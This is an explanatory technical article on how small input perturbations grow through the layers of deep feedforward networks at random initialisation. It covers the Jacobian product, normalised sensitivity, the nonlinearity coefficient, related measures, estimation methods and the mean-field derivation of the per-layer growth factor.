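# Exploding input-output sensitivity in deep feedforward networks

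## What does it mean for a deep network to be sensitive to its input?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Its input-output sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Every useful network needs some sensitivity. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, has to give different answers for a 3 and an 8. In some deep networks, though, a tiny change to the input grows by a roughly constant factor at each step of the computation, and after enough steps the output reflects accidental details of the input more than its content. Researchers call this exploding sensitivity. Most of the theory concerns networks whose parameters are still random, before any training. There is separate evidence on whether the sensitivity survives training.

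### Layers and random weights

A feedforward network computes its output in a fixed sequence of layers. Values pass from each layer to the next and never return to an earlier one. The input x_0 is a list of numbers, for instance the 784 pixel brightnesses of a 28-by-28 image of a digit. Layer l takes the list x_(l−1) from the layer below and first forms weighted sums,

h_l = W_l x_(l−1) + b_l,

where the matrix W_l holds the weights and the list b_l holds the biases, constants that shift each sum up or down. The entries of h_l are the pre-activations. The layer then applies a fixed function φ, the activation function, to each pre-activation separately:

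x_l = φ(h_l).

Each entry of x_l belongs to one unit, or neuron. A network's width N is the number of units in a layer, and its depth L is the number of layers. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 100 layers as a typical range.

Without an activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Two activation functions recur throughout the literature on sensitivity. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that nearly equals its input close to zero and flattens towards −1 and 1 away from zero. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Their slopes matter more here than their values. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on either side, while the slope of ReLU is 1 for positive pre-activations and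 0 for negative ones.

Before training, a network's weights and biases are usually drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The weights have variance σ_w²/N, where N is the network's width, and the biases have variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps a sum of N terms from growing with the width. A deep network therefore "starts as a random function" (Caesar, 2026, *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*). Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, gives two reasons to study the network at this point. The random draw determines which functions the network is biased towards before it is trained on any data, and faults present at the start probably hinder training.

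### Following a perturbed copy through the layers

Suppose the same network processes two inputs, a clean one and a copy with a small perturbation added. Both copies meet the same weights and the same biases. When we subtract one copy's weighted sums from the other's, the biases cancel, and the difference in pre-activations is exactly

δh_l = W_l δx_(l−1),

where δ marks the difference between the copies. The activation function comes next. For a small enough difference, the change in φ is close to its slope at the clean value times the change in its argument, so for each unit

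δx_l ≈ φ′(h_l) · δh_l.

The rule is to multiply the perturbation by the weight matrix and then multiply each unit's result by the slope of the activation function φ. This first-order rule ignores the curvature of φ, and Labatie notes that its error becomes negligible as the perturbation shrinks.

A single layer can stretch a perturbation in one direction and leave its length almost unchanged in another. For example, suppose a tanh layer has two units and no biases, with weights 1.5 and −0.8 into the first unit and 0.6 and 1.2 into the second. The clean input (0.4, 0.5) produces pre-activations of 0.2 and 0.84. Raising the first input by 0.01 raises the pre-activations by 0.015 and 0.006. The slope of tanh is 0.96 at 0.2 and 0.53 at 0.84, so the outputs rise by about 0.0144 and 0.0032. The length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squares) therefore grows from 0.01 to about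 0.0148, an increase of 48 per cent. This is a first-order estimate, and the exact calculation gives 0.0147. Raising the second input by 0.01 instead gives a length of about 0.00998.

### One matrix per layer

The matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs is the input-output Jacobian, J. The perturbation rule gives it directly. Let D_l be the diagonal matrix that carries the slopes φ′(h_l) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Layer l then multiplies a perturbation by D_l W_l, and the whole network multiplies it by

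J = D_L W_L · D_(L−1) W_(L−1) · … · D_1 W_1,

with the first layer's matrix on the right because it acts first. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, start from this product, and it holds for any weights, random or trained. The weight matrices are the same for every input, but the slopes depend on the clean signal, so J differs from one input to another. In a ReLU network each D_l contains only zeros and ones: the layer passes on the perturbation of its active units and deletes the rest.

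To follow a single perturbation, one can push it through the network one layer at a time, without computing the full product. Borkar (2026), in *Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks*, uses this to treat depth as time. The input is the starting state of a dynamical system, each layer is one time step, and the perturbation obeys a linear equation. How a deep network changes a small disturbance is then the same question that chaos researchers ask about weather and other moving systems. The approach also extends beyond the simple architecture above. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) applies the same first-order rule to random noise added to the numerical representation of a language model's input text.

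### How depth compounds

If every layer multiplies the length of a perturbation by the same number, then L layers multiply it by that number to the power L. In a deep network, even a factor slightly above or below 1 can therefore make the perturbation grow or shrink greatly.

| Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 13,800 |
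| 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

Grosse's lecture notes, *Exploding and Vanishing Gradients*, use the 50-step case as their standard illustration. If each layer scales a perturbation by a factor that differs from 1 by ten per cent, the effect is harmless over ten layers but severe over a hundred. A one per cent difference hardly matters at either depth. Pennington and colleagues use "chaotic phase" for the settings of σ_w and σ_b at which perturbations grow, and "ordered phase" for those at which they shrink.

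As the two-unit example shows, a real layer stretches different perturbations by different factors. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (Philipp, Song and Carbonell, 2017) gives two conditions that exponential growth requires. Each layer must stretch an average perturbation, relative to the signal, by about the same factor above 1, and the average stretch of the whole network must be close to the product of the layers' average stretches. The second condition would fail if the perturbations leaving each layer lay mainly in directions that the next layer shrinks.

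A tanh layer keeps every value between −1 and 1, however many layers come before it. Grosse contrasts this squashing in the forward pass with the derivatives used in training, which follow a purely linear rule that does not stop them from blowing up. A network's activations can therefore stay small while its Jacobian grows by orders of magnitude.

### Why a large derivative proves little

A network with an enormous Jacobian is not necessarily too sensitive to its input. Multiplying any network's output by 100, as a change of units might, makes every derivative 100 times larger. The differences between its outputs for different inputs also grow 100-fold, so the network has gained no real sensitivity.

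Philipp and colleagues prove that any network that trains successfully can be rescaled so that its Jacobians grow exponentially with depth, at any chosen rate, while it still reaches the same predictions in the same number of training steps. The rescaling makes the values grow by an extra constant factor from each layer to the next, and adjusts the weights and the sizes of the training steps to match. Exponential growth of the Jacobian therefore cannot be the definition of the problem. The perturbation has to be compared with the signal, and in particular with how much the signal varies from one input to another, as normalised measures of sensitivity do.

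The main concern is that the perturbation overtakes the signal. If the signal keeps a constant size and a perturbation starts out a thousand times smaller but grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, the two are equal after about 73 layers. Labatie describes this with a signal-to-noise ratio. Every input carries a little random noise, and the ratio compares the variance of the signal with the variance of the noise at each layer. If the ratio falls towards zero, the signal is, in Labatie's phrase, "drowned in the noise", and the layers above can only guess. The gradients that train those layers are then noise too, so training takes random steps and the error does not fall.

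This argument describes a limit that a network of finite depth only approaches, and it assumes that the inputs are noisy. A network is a deterministic function, so if its inputs are perfectly clean, it may still send different inputs to different outputs, however high its sensitivity. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) analyzes this case. When sensitivity explodes, almost any two inputs end up nearly the same distance apart at the output, however close they were to begin with (the exceptions are inputs that are almost identical, or negatives of each other). Later layers might still learn the right answer for each training example, but they would be very unlikely to do well on new examples, because similarity at the output would no longer be related to similarity at the input. This seems a more careful statement of the danger, and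 it does not depend on noise in the data.

### Training gradients and worst cases are different questions

Discussions of exploding sensitivity often conflate it with exploding gradients. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the network's error with respect to its weights, and training moves each weight a small step against its derivative. Dadoun and colleagues write the derivative for a single weight in layer k as the error signal at the unit the weight feeds, times the activation the weight multiplies. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes the error signal at layer k by starting from the error at the output and multiplying it by the matrices of all the layers in between, in reverse order. These matrices contain the same weights and slopes that carry a perturbation forward. *Random orthogonal additive filters* (2022) observes that the operator that takes the error back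 to the first layer is the transpose of the input-output Jacobian, which is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged.

A random matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors. Caesar uses this to show that, over random networks, the squared length of a gradient backpropagated from a random direction at the output has exactly the same distribution as the squared distance between two nearby inputs. The result holds at any width, but it concerns networks at initialisation.

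In practice, the training gradient can still be small while the network's sensitivity to its input is high, because the gradient contains the error at the output, which shrinks to zero when the network fits its examples. Gradient clipping scales down any gradient longer than a chosen threshold, and optimisers such as Adam rescale different parts of the gradient separately. Both change the steps that training takes, but not how the current network responds to its input. Philipp and colleagues argue that exploding gradients are a sign of a harder underlying problem, rather than a numerical nuisance that such rescaling cures.

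The study of exploding gradients goes back to Hochreiter's (1991) diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, written in German. Hochreiter worked mainly on recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each time step and can be unfolded into a feedforward network with one layer per step. He found that a weight's influence on the output depends on a product of the slopes and weights along the way, and that this product grows or shrinks exponentially. The average slope of his activation function was about 0.22, so with small starting weights the error mostly faded away. Where it grew instead, weights sometimes became too large for the computer's number format. A 1994 analysis by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi traced the difficulty to the matrix product, as *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*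 recounts. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) designed the long short-term memory network to keep the flow of error constant. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) calls vanishing and exploding gradients "widely known issues".

The discussion so far has covered typical small perturbations, which point in random directions, but a network can be much more sensitive to the worst perturbation. Pennington and colleagues stress that a network can preserve the length of vectors on average and still greatly stretch or shrink particular ones. An adversary would choose a perturbation that the network stretches. The strictest measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, which accounts for both the worst direction and the worst starting point.

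At the input (0.4, 0.5), the two-unit layer stretches a random direction by a factor of 1.26 (the root mean square over all directions) and the worst direction by 1.63. Its worst factor over all inputs is 1.70, which it reaches at an input of zero, where both slopes equal 1. These numbers are close together for a single layer, but ten layers at 1.70 each would stretch a direction about twenty times as much as ten layers at 1.26 each. The true gap is at most this large, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most.

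## How is sensitivity measured so that different networks can be compared?

Researchers have proposed several measures of sensitivity. They agree on simple cases, but they divide by different quantities and average in different ways, so the same network can look stable by one measure and explosive by another. All of them apply before or after training, though most published values come from networks at initialisation.

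### Normalised sensitivity

Labatie compares two spreads at each layer. The signal variance V_l is how much a unit's value varies from one input to another, averaged over the units of layer l. The perturbation variance P_l is the mean square of the change that a little random noise at the input causes in a unit, averaged over units, inputs and draws of the noise. The noise is white, meaning that every entry of the input receives an independent disturbance of the same small variance. The normalised sensitivity is

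S_l = √(P_l / V_l) ÷ √(P_0 / V_0),

where layer 0 is the input. Labatie writes this quantity as χ with a superscript l, which invites confusion with the growth factor χ_1, a different quantity that describes a single layer of an infinitely wide random network. The strength of the noise cancels out of S_l, because a small perturbation passes through the network linearly. The noise is therefore only a device, and S_l describes the network and its data.

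The signal-to-noise ratio at layer l is V_l / P_l. Squaring the definition of S_l shows that S_l² is this ratio at the input divided by the ratio at layer l. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio), the signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by 20 log10 S_l over the first l layers. It falls by about 6 decibels when S_l is 2 and by 60 when S_l is 1,000. If S_l grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, the ratio falls by about 0.83 decibels per layer. When S_l is below 1, the ratio improves. Labatie calls networks with S_l above 1 noise amplifiers and those with S_l below 1 noise reducers, and defines exploding sensitivity as an S_l that stays above exp(γl) for some positive constant γ.

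S_l also has a reading that does not mention noise. To first order, the change in unit i is the sum of the input disturbances, each multiplied by the unit's derivative with respect to that input. The disturbances are independent, so the cross terms average to zero, and the mean square change equals P_0 times the sum of the unit's squared derivatives. Averaged over units and inputs, this gives

P_l / P_0 = G_l²,

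where G_l is the root-mean-square length of a unit's gradient with respect to the input. Now consider the simplest possible map with the same output variance, which multiplies every input by the constant c = √(V_l / V_0). Each of its outputs has one non-zero derivative, equal to c. Dividing the two gives G_l / c = S_l. Normalised sensitivity is thus the factor by which the network is more sensitive than a plain rescaling with the same output spread.

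Changing the output's units multiplies G_l and c by the same factor, and adding a constant to the output changes neither. The rescaled networks of Philipp and colleagues therefore have the same S_l as the originals.

Labatie's conference poster writes the variances as traces of covariance matrices (the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries), which shows that rotating a layer's units into new combinations has no effect either. The poster computes the variances before the activation function, and the paper computes them after it, so published values of S_l can refer to different points within a layer.

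### A sine wave as a test case

The function f(x) = sin(kx), with k a whole number and x uniform between −π and π, allows an exact calculation. The input has variance π²/3. The derivative is k cos(kx), whose mean square is k²/2, and the output has variance 1/2. So

S² = (k²/2) · (π²/3) ÷ (1/2) = k²π²/3, and S = kπ/√3.

A single wave, sin(x), has a sensitivity of about 1.8, and ten waves, sin(10x), have a sensitivity of about 18. The corresponding losses are 5.2 and 25.2 decibels. The function 100 sin(10x) has derivatives a hundred times larger than those of sin(10x) but the same sensitivity.

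The number also has a geometric meaning. The output of sin(10x) always lies between −1 and 1, but its tangent line at x = 0 stays in that interval for only 3.2 per cent of the input range. A straight-line approximation cannot be accurate outside the interval, so many short lines are needed to cover the curve. Philipp and Carbonell (2018) use a similar picture to motivate their own measure in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*.

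### Perturbations shaped like the data

White noise has the same variance in every input, but the inputs in real data differ in variance. Suppose a network has two inputs, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.01, and outputs the second unchanged. Its S is 7.1, because the noise is smaller than the first input but much larger than the second. If the network outputs the first input instead, S is 0.71. S is misleading here as a measure of nonlinearity, since both functions are linear, though it correctly reflects that equal noise distorts the low-variance input more.

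Philipp and Carbonell wanted a measure of bending that they could compute before training to predict a network's test error. Their nonlinearity coefficient, or NLC, gives the perturbations the same covariance as the data:

NLC = √( E[Tr(J Cov_x Jᵀ)] / Tr(Cov_f) ).

J is the input-output Jacobian, Cov_x and Cov_f are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs across the data, Tr is the trace, and E is the average over inputs. A linear map f(x) = Ax + b has Jacobian A everywhere and output covariance A Cov_x Aᵀ, so its coefficient is exactly 1. Both functions in the two-input example have a coefficient of 1.

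The two measures are equal when the input covariance is isotropic, meaning that all inputs have the same variance s² and are uncorrelated. Cov_x is then s² times the identity matrix, so the numerator is s² times the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the number of outputs times the average squared gradient length G². The denominator is the number of outputs times the output variance V. Therefore NLC² = s²G²/V, which is S² because s² is the input variance V_0. In general, the nonlinearity coefficient is unchanged by any invertible linear mixing of the inputs, provided that the first layer undoes the mixing, whereas S is unchanged only by rotations and uniform rescaling. S is better for studying sensor noise, and the nonlinearity coefficient is better for comparing architectures on unevenly scaled data.

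Philipp and Carbonell tested whether their coefficient measures nonlinearity. They sampled fully connected architectures at random and checked how far a linear approximation holds at initialisation. For a given input, they chose a random direction shaped like the data and lengthened the step until the approximation was off by more than a factor of two. The reciprocal of the longest accurate step, in units of the data's spread, is a direct measure of nonlinearity. Its median over 1,000 draws per architecture closely matched the coefficient. They left out the most extreme networks, for which the steps were too small to compute. Three years later, Philipp (2021) added a study of convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern of weights at every position of an image, in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design*.

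### When the value can fall below 1

For normally distributed inputs, the nonlinearity coefficient is never below 1. Philipp gives this as a theorem, and it follows from a classical result, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. If x is normal with covariance Σ and g is a smooth function with gradient ∇g, then

Var g(x) ≤ E[ ∇gᵀ Σ ∇g ].

Summing this inequality over the network's outputs gives Tr(Cov_f) ≤ E[Tr(J Cov_x Jᵀ)], so the fraction under the square root is at least 1.

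The reason is easiest to see with one standard normal input. Any reasonable function of it is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other and come one to each degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let a_n be the weight on degree n. The function's variance is the sum of a_n² over all degrees from 1 upwards, and its mean squared slope is the sum of n·a_n². The squared coefficient is therefore the average degree, weighted by each degree's share of the variance. Every degree in this average is at least 1, so the coefficient is at least 1, and it equals 1 only for a straight line. If the function's best linear fit is flat, the average starts at degree 2 and the coefficient is at least √2. Philipp proves this bound too, and the function s² attains it.

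The bound does not apply to data that fall into clusters. Labatie illustrates this with inputs from two narrow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The function equals −1 up to x = −0.25, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.25 and stays there. Only 0.6 per cent of the inputs fall on the slope. The mean squared derivative is 0.099, the input variance is 1.09 and the output variance is almost 1, so S is about 0.33. The function removes noise within each cluster on its flat parts but preserves the difference between the clusters, as a good classifier should. If the inputs instead follow a single bell curve with the same variance of 1.09, the same function has an S of about 1.9.

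S therefore depends on both the network and the data distribution, and two networks are comparable only on the same data with the same preprocessing. The shape of the distribution matters even without clusters. On the uniform inputs of the sine example, sin(x/2) covers half a wave and has an S of 0.91.

### How the coefficient compounds

Philipp and Carbonell also computed the coefficient of single activation functions for a standard normal input, as the square root of the ratio of the mean squared slope to the output variance. For ReLU, the mean squared slope is 1/2 and the output variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341, so the coefficient is 1.211. In a wide random network with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit to zero mean and unit variance over a batch of inputs, the pre-activations are approximately standard normal. Each layer should then multiply the network's coefficient by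 roughly the coefficient of its activation function. To check this, they measured random networks with 49 layers and 48 activation layers.

| Activation function | Coefficient of one function | Its 48th power | Measured in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (an S-curve from 0 to 1) | 1.017 | 2.25 | 3.06 |
| SELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) | 1.035 | 5.21 | 7.06 |
| tanh | 1.085 | 50.2 | 59.9 |
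| ReLU | 1.211 | 9,793 | 7,376 |
| Square (s²) | 1.414 | 1.67 × 10⁷ | 4.28 × 10¹² |

For the first four functions, the prediction is within about 40 per cent over a range in which the coefficient varies more than a thousandfold. It fails badly for the square function, which makes a few inputs grow with depth while most collapse towards zero, so that the pre-activations are far from normally distributed. Philipp later derived the rule for wide fully connected networks from mean-field theory, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width.

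### Three other measures

The gradient scale coefficient of Philipp and colleagues needs only one input. Between the input and layer l it is

GSC = (‖J‖ / √N_0) · |x_0| / |x_l|,

where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, N_0 is the number of inputs, and the bars denote the length of a list of values. It is the relative change in layer l's values, on average over random directions, per unit of relative change in the input. The formula works between any two layers, and the last of them can be the error itself. Philipp and colleagues prove that no rescaling that leaves the network's predictions alone can alter it.

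The weakness of the gradient scale coefficient is that it divides by the size of the signal and not by how much the signal varies. Adding 100 to the function sin(10x) leaves S at 18 but lowers the gradient scale coefficient to at most 0.32 at every input, because the output is always close to 100. A network that sends all its inputs to nearly the same point can look harmless by this measure for the same reason. The two measures are related through what Philipp and Carbonell call output bias, the root-mean-square length of a layer's values divided by the root-mean-square length of their deviations from the mean. If one averages squared lengths over the data, S_l equals the gradient scale coefficient times the output bias at layer l, divided by the same bias at the input. Some of the random architectures in their study had an output bias above 1,000, so on centred inputs the two measures would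 differ by more than a factor of 1,000.

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent comes from the study of chaotic systems, with depth in the role of time. It is

λ_L = (1/L) · ln( |δx_L| / |δx_0| ),

the average over layers of the logarithm of the stretch. An exponent of 0.095 corresponds to growth by a factor of 1.1 per layer, and a negative exponent means that perturbations shrink. Averaging logarithms describes the typical network, whereas averaging squares lets rare networks dominate. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by 4 or by 1/4 with equal probability. After ten layers the average squared length has grown 1,878-fold, but the median has not grown at all and the expected exponent is zero.

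The exponent does not account for the size of the signal. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases adds 0.69 to the exponent but leaves S_l unchanged. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) studies random networks in which some neurons use tanh and the others use Swish, a smooth function close to ReLU for large inputs. The exponent crosses zero when about 83 per cent of the neurons use Swish, and two other diagnostics change at the same point. Above that proportion, the signal also grows with depth, so a positive exponent does not establish that noise overtakes signal. For a network whose signal size has settled to a constant, the paper gives the exponent as half the logarithm of χ_1, the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation perpendicular to the signal.

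The averaged partial Jacobian norm measures sensitivity between a hidden layer k and a later layer l. It is the sum of the squared derivatives of layer l's pre-activations with respect to layer k's, divided by the width of layer l and averaged over random initialisations. Starting from a hidden layer removes the effect of input details such as the number of entries. In a very wide network, each further layer multiplies the norm by a predictable factor, which makes it convenient for theory. But because it averages squares, rare networks with very large derivatives can dominate it, and like the Lyapunov exponent, it does not measure the perturbation relative to the signal.

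| Measure | What it divides by | What it averages | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sensitivity S_l | Signal variance, at layer l and at the input | Squares, over inputs and white noise | Unequal variances among the inputs |
| Nonlinearity coefficient | Output variance | Squares, over inputs and perturbations shaped like the data | Noise unlike the data |
| Gradient scale coefficient | Length of the values for one input | Squares, over random directions | Whether different inputs stay distinct |
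| Finite-time Lyapunov exponent | Depth | Logarithms, over inputs and perturbations | Growth or decay of the signal |
| Averaged partial Jacobian norm | Width of the upper layer | Squares, over random networks | The signal, and the typical network |

All five average over directions in some way. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, none of them bounds the response to the worst perturbation.

### Estimating the values

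Nobody needs to compute a full Jacobian to estimate S_l. Random probe vectors are enough:

1. Pass a sample of inputs through the network and record the mean of every unit. Pass the sample through again and average the squared deviations from those means, which gives V_l for each layer.
2. Give each input a probe, a list of independent standard normal numbers as long as the input. Carry it forward beside the input, layer by layer, with the first-order perturbation rule. Standard software does this under the name Jacobian-vector product.
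3. At each layer, compute the mean square of all the probe entries, add its logarithm to a running total T_l, and divide all the probes by the root mean square.
4. Read off ln S_l = ½ (T_l − ln V_l + ln V_0).
5. Repeat with new probes and newly drawn weights, and report the average of ln S_l with its spread.

The division in the third step prevents overflow. The largest number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a perturbation that doubles at every layer exceeds it after 128 layers, and its square exceeds it after 64 layers. Dividing all probes by a common number preserves their relative sizes, as S_l requires. Dividing each probe by its own length and averaging the logarithms gives the Lyapunov exponent instead. Lesser and Chowdhury do this, discarding the first five layers so that the starting direction has little influence.

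Few probes are needed. In the worst case, where all the growth is in one direction, the squared stretch from a single probe has a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean. With 200 probes, the error falls to about 10 per cent in P_l and 5 per cent in S_l.

For the nonlinearity coefficient, the probe can be a second data point minus the mean of the data, because such differences have covariance Cov_x. Philipp and Carbonell instead backpropagate a random normal vector u from the output to the input to obtain uᵀJ, take its inner product with a data point minus the mean, and square the result. The average over many draws estimates the numerator of the coefficient. They used 100 batches of 250 inputs. This method needs a separate backward pass for each output layer, whereas a forward probe covers every layer in one pass.

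Computing the variance in two passes is more reliable than subtracting the squared mean from the mean square after a single pass. Philipp and Carbonell warn that the single-pass method fails when the output bias is large, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. With the 24 significant bits of 32-bit arithmetic, it fails at an output bias of about 4,000, while the two-pass method works up to about 17 million.

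Batch normalisation complicates the measurement further because the output for one input depends on the others in its batch. Philipp and Carbonell therefore treat a whole batch as a single large input and include the derivatives that pass through the batch's mean and variance. Labatie treats each unit's mean and variance as fixed numbers computed from the sample. In most of Labatie's experiments, each of 1,000 random networks received 64 images. A sample this small understates the growth of S_l in batch-normalised networks without skip connections (shortcuts that carry values past some layers). Among n values with zero mean and unit variance, the most extreme possible value is √(n − 1), so a small sample limits how far a few inputs can lie from the rest. Labatie found that S_l grew faster with more images.

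### Common errors

Many people estimate sensitivity by running the network on an input and on a slightly altered copy, then dividing the difference between the outputs by the size of the alteration. This is accurate only if the difference between the two runs stays small at every layer. For sin(kx) and a step ε, the estimate equals the true sensitivity times |sin(kε/2)| / (kε/2). With k = 10, the estimate is 4 per cent too low for a step of 0.1 and 81 per cent too low for a step of 1. For a step of one full period, it is zero.

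The error from using a finite perturbation builds up with depth. A perturbation that starts at a millionth of the signal and grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer reaches the size of the signal after about 145 layers. It cannot grow much further, so the measured curve flattens and the network appears to have stabilised. Much smaller perturbations suffer from rounding error, because 32-bit numbers carry only about seven significant digits. Jacobian-vector products avoid both problems. Lesser and Chowdhury found that finite perturbations and Jacobian-vector products gave identical per-layer factors in their networks.

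The raw size of a gradient or Jacobian does not measure nonlinearity, because rescaling can change it without changing what the network learns. Philipp and Carbonell trained a five-layer batch-normalised ReLU network on a small dataset of wave measurements, where it reached a test error of 13 per cent. When they multiplied all the inputs by a constant, the gradient with respect to the input shrank by the same factor, but the network learned in exactly the same way and the test error did not change. Multiplying the training error by a constant, and dividing the size of the training steps by it, also changed the gradient without affecting the result. Neither change affects the nonlinearity coefficient.

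Correlations between inputs can also be misleading. Adding a constant to every input entry makes any two inputs look more alike. In one network, the first batch normalisation removes the constant, so the outputs stay the same, but the correlation between the two inputs appears to fall more by the time they reach the output.

A steady gradient does not guarantee a low coefficient either. Philipp and Carbonell consider a sawtooth activation function, which zigzags with a slope of 1 or −1 whatever its period p. Its output ranges only from −p/4 to p/4. When p is small compared with the spread of a standard normal input, the output has a variance of about p²/48, so the coefficient is about 6.9/p. A sawtooth with a period of 0.1 has a coefficient of about 69.

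## Why does a random network multiply small perturbations at every layer?

How much a random layer stretches a perturbation depends on its weights, on the input and on the direction of the perturbation. In a very wide network these details average out, and every layer multiplies the squared length of almost any small perturbation by nearly the same number, χ_1, which depends only on the activation function and the settings σ_w and σ_b. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri et al., 2016) derived this number with mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces an average over many interacting parts with its expected value. The result describes networks at initialisation and is exact only at infinite width.

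### Pre-activations in a wide layer

Written out for a single unit i, the pre-activation is

h_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i,

where the x_j are the N activations of the layer below and Σ_j is the sum over all of them. Hold those activations fixed and draw the weights and the bias at random. Each term is then a normal number times a constant, and a sum of independent normal numbers is itself normal. So h_i has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

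σ_w² · (1/N) Σ_j x_j² + σ_b².

The factor 1/N comes from the weight variance σ_w²/N. All units in the layer have this variance, and they are independent because each has its own weights. Caesar notes that this holds exactly at any width. Weights from another distribution with finite variance give nearly the same result in a wide layer because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal, whatever the distribution of each term.

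The average (1/N) Σ_j x_j² over a layer's N units depends on the random weights in earlier layers, so it varies between networks by a relative amount of order 1/√N. In the limit of infinite width, this variation disappears and the average equals its expected value. The units of one layer in one network are then a very large sample from a single normal distribution, which the variance describes completely. Physicists call this self-averaging, because one large random system behaves like the average over all such systems.

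Two inputs to the same network pass through the same weights, so their pre-activations at a unit, h_i and h_i′, are jointly normal. Their joint distribution depends on one more number, their covariance, which is σ_w² · (1/N) Σ_j x_j x_j′ + σ_b².

### How the signal size settles

The signal size q_l is the mean square of the pre-activations in layer l. In the layer below, each pre-activation is √q_(l−1) times a standard normal number z, and the activation function turns it into φ(√q_(l−1) z). Putting this into the variance formula gives a map from one layer's signal size to the next:

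q_l = σ_w² E[φ(√q_(l−1) z)²] + σ_b²,

where E is the average over z. The first layer has no activation function below it, so q_1 = σ_w² q_0 + σ_b², with q_0 the mean square of the input entries.

Poole and colleagues found three cases for tanh networks. Without biases, every signal shrinks to zero if σ_w is below 1, whereas if σ_w is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until both reach the same non-zero size q*. With biases of any strength, all signals converge to a single size, which is non-zero because each layer adds new random constants to the signal.

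The size of the input therefore soon stops mattering. At first, it seems puzzling that a layer can preserve the size of the signal yet enlarge a small change to it.

### The correlation of two inputs

Suppose that both inputs have reached the size q*. What remains to follow is their correlation c, the covariance of their pre-activations divided by q*. It is 1 for identical signals and 0 for unrelated ones. The squared distance between the two signals, averaged over units, is 2q*(1 − c), so a small distance corresponds to a correlation just below 1. The covariance formula gives the map

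c_l = ( σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)] + σ_b² ) / q*,

where u and u′ are normal with variance q* and correlation c_(l−1).

A correlation of 1 always stays at 1, because identical inputs produce identical outputs. The slope of the map at that point determines what happens to inputs that are nearly identical. Price's theorem, which Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) derive in their *Lecture notes*, supplies the slope in one line. It states that the derivative of E[φ(u) φ(u′)] with respect to the covariance of u and u′ is E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)]. At a correlation of 1, u and u′ coincide, and the slope is

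χ_1 = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

For nearly identical inputs, 1 − c_l ≈ χ_1 (1 − c_(l−1)), so each layer multiplies their squared distance by about χ_1 and their distance by about √χ_1.

Following the perturbation directly gives the same number. By the first-order rule, the change at a unit is Σ_j W_ij φ′(h_j) δh_j, and its mean square is σ_w² times the average of φ′(h_j)² δh_j² over the layer below. If the perturbation is independent of the signal, this average factors into the product of the two averages, so each layer multiplies the mean square change by σ_w² E[φ′²]. A perturbation perpendicular to the signal is independent of it, because jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent. Such a perturbation also stays perpendicular from layer to layer.

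A perturbation along the signal shrinks instead, because it changes the signal's size, and the size map corrects such changes. Helias and colleagues give the factor for a small error in q as σ_w² E[φ′² + φφ″]. For tanh, φφ″ is negative because the curve bends towards zero on both sides, so this factor is smaller than χ_1. It must also be below 1 for the size to settle. After a few layers, nearly all of the remaining perturbation is perpendicular to the signal.

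### Why the factor can exceed 1

Small perturbations grow because the activation function saturates and the weights are strong. An activation function such as tanh compresses large values, which shrinks the signal at every layer. To keep the signal's size steady, the weights must make up for this loss. But the activation function shrinks a small perturbation proportionally less than the signal, because many units have inputs near zero, where the slope is almost 1. Weights strong enough to maintain the signal therefore make the perturbation grow.

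The expansion in Hermite polynomials, which also gives the lower bound on the nonlinearity coefficient, makes this exact. When two standard normal numbers have correlation c, their degree-n polynomials have correlation cⁿ. The correlation map is therefore a power series:

c_l = p_0 + p_1 c + p_2 c² + p_3 c³ + …

Here p_n is the share of the signal size q* that comes from degree n, and p_0 includes the biases and any constant part of the activation function. The shares add up to 1, and the slope of the series at c = 1 is p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + …, so χ_1 is the average degree. The linear part of the activation function passes small differences on unchanged, the curved parts magnify them, and the biases dilute them because both inputs receive the same bias.

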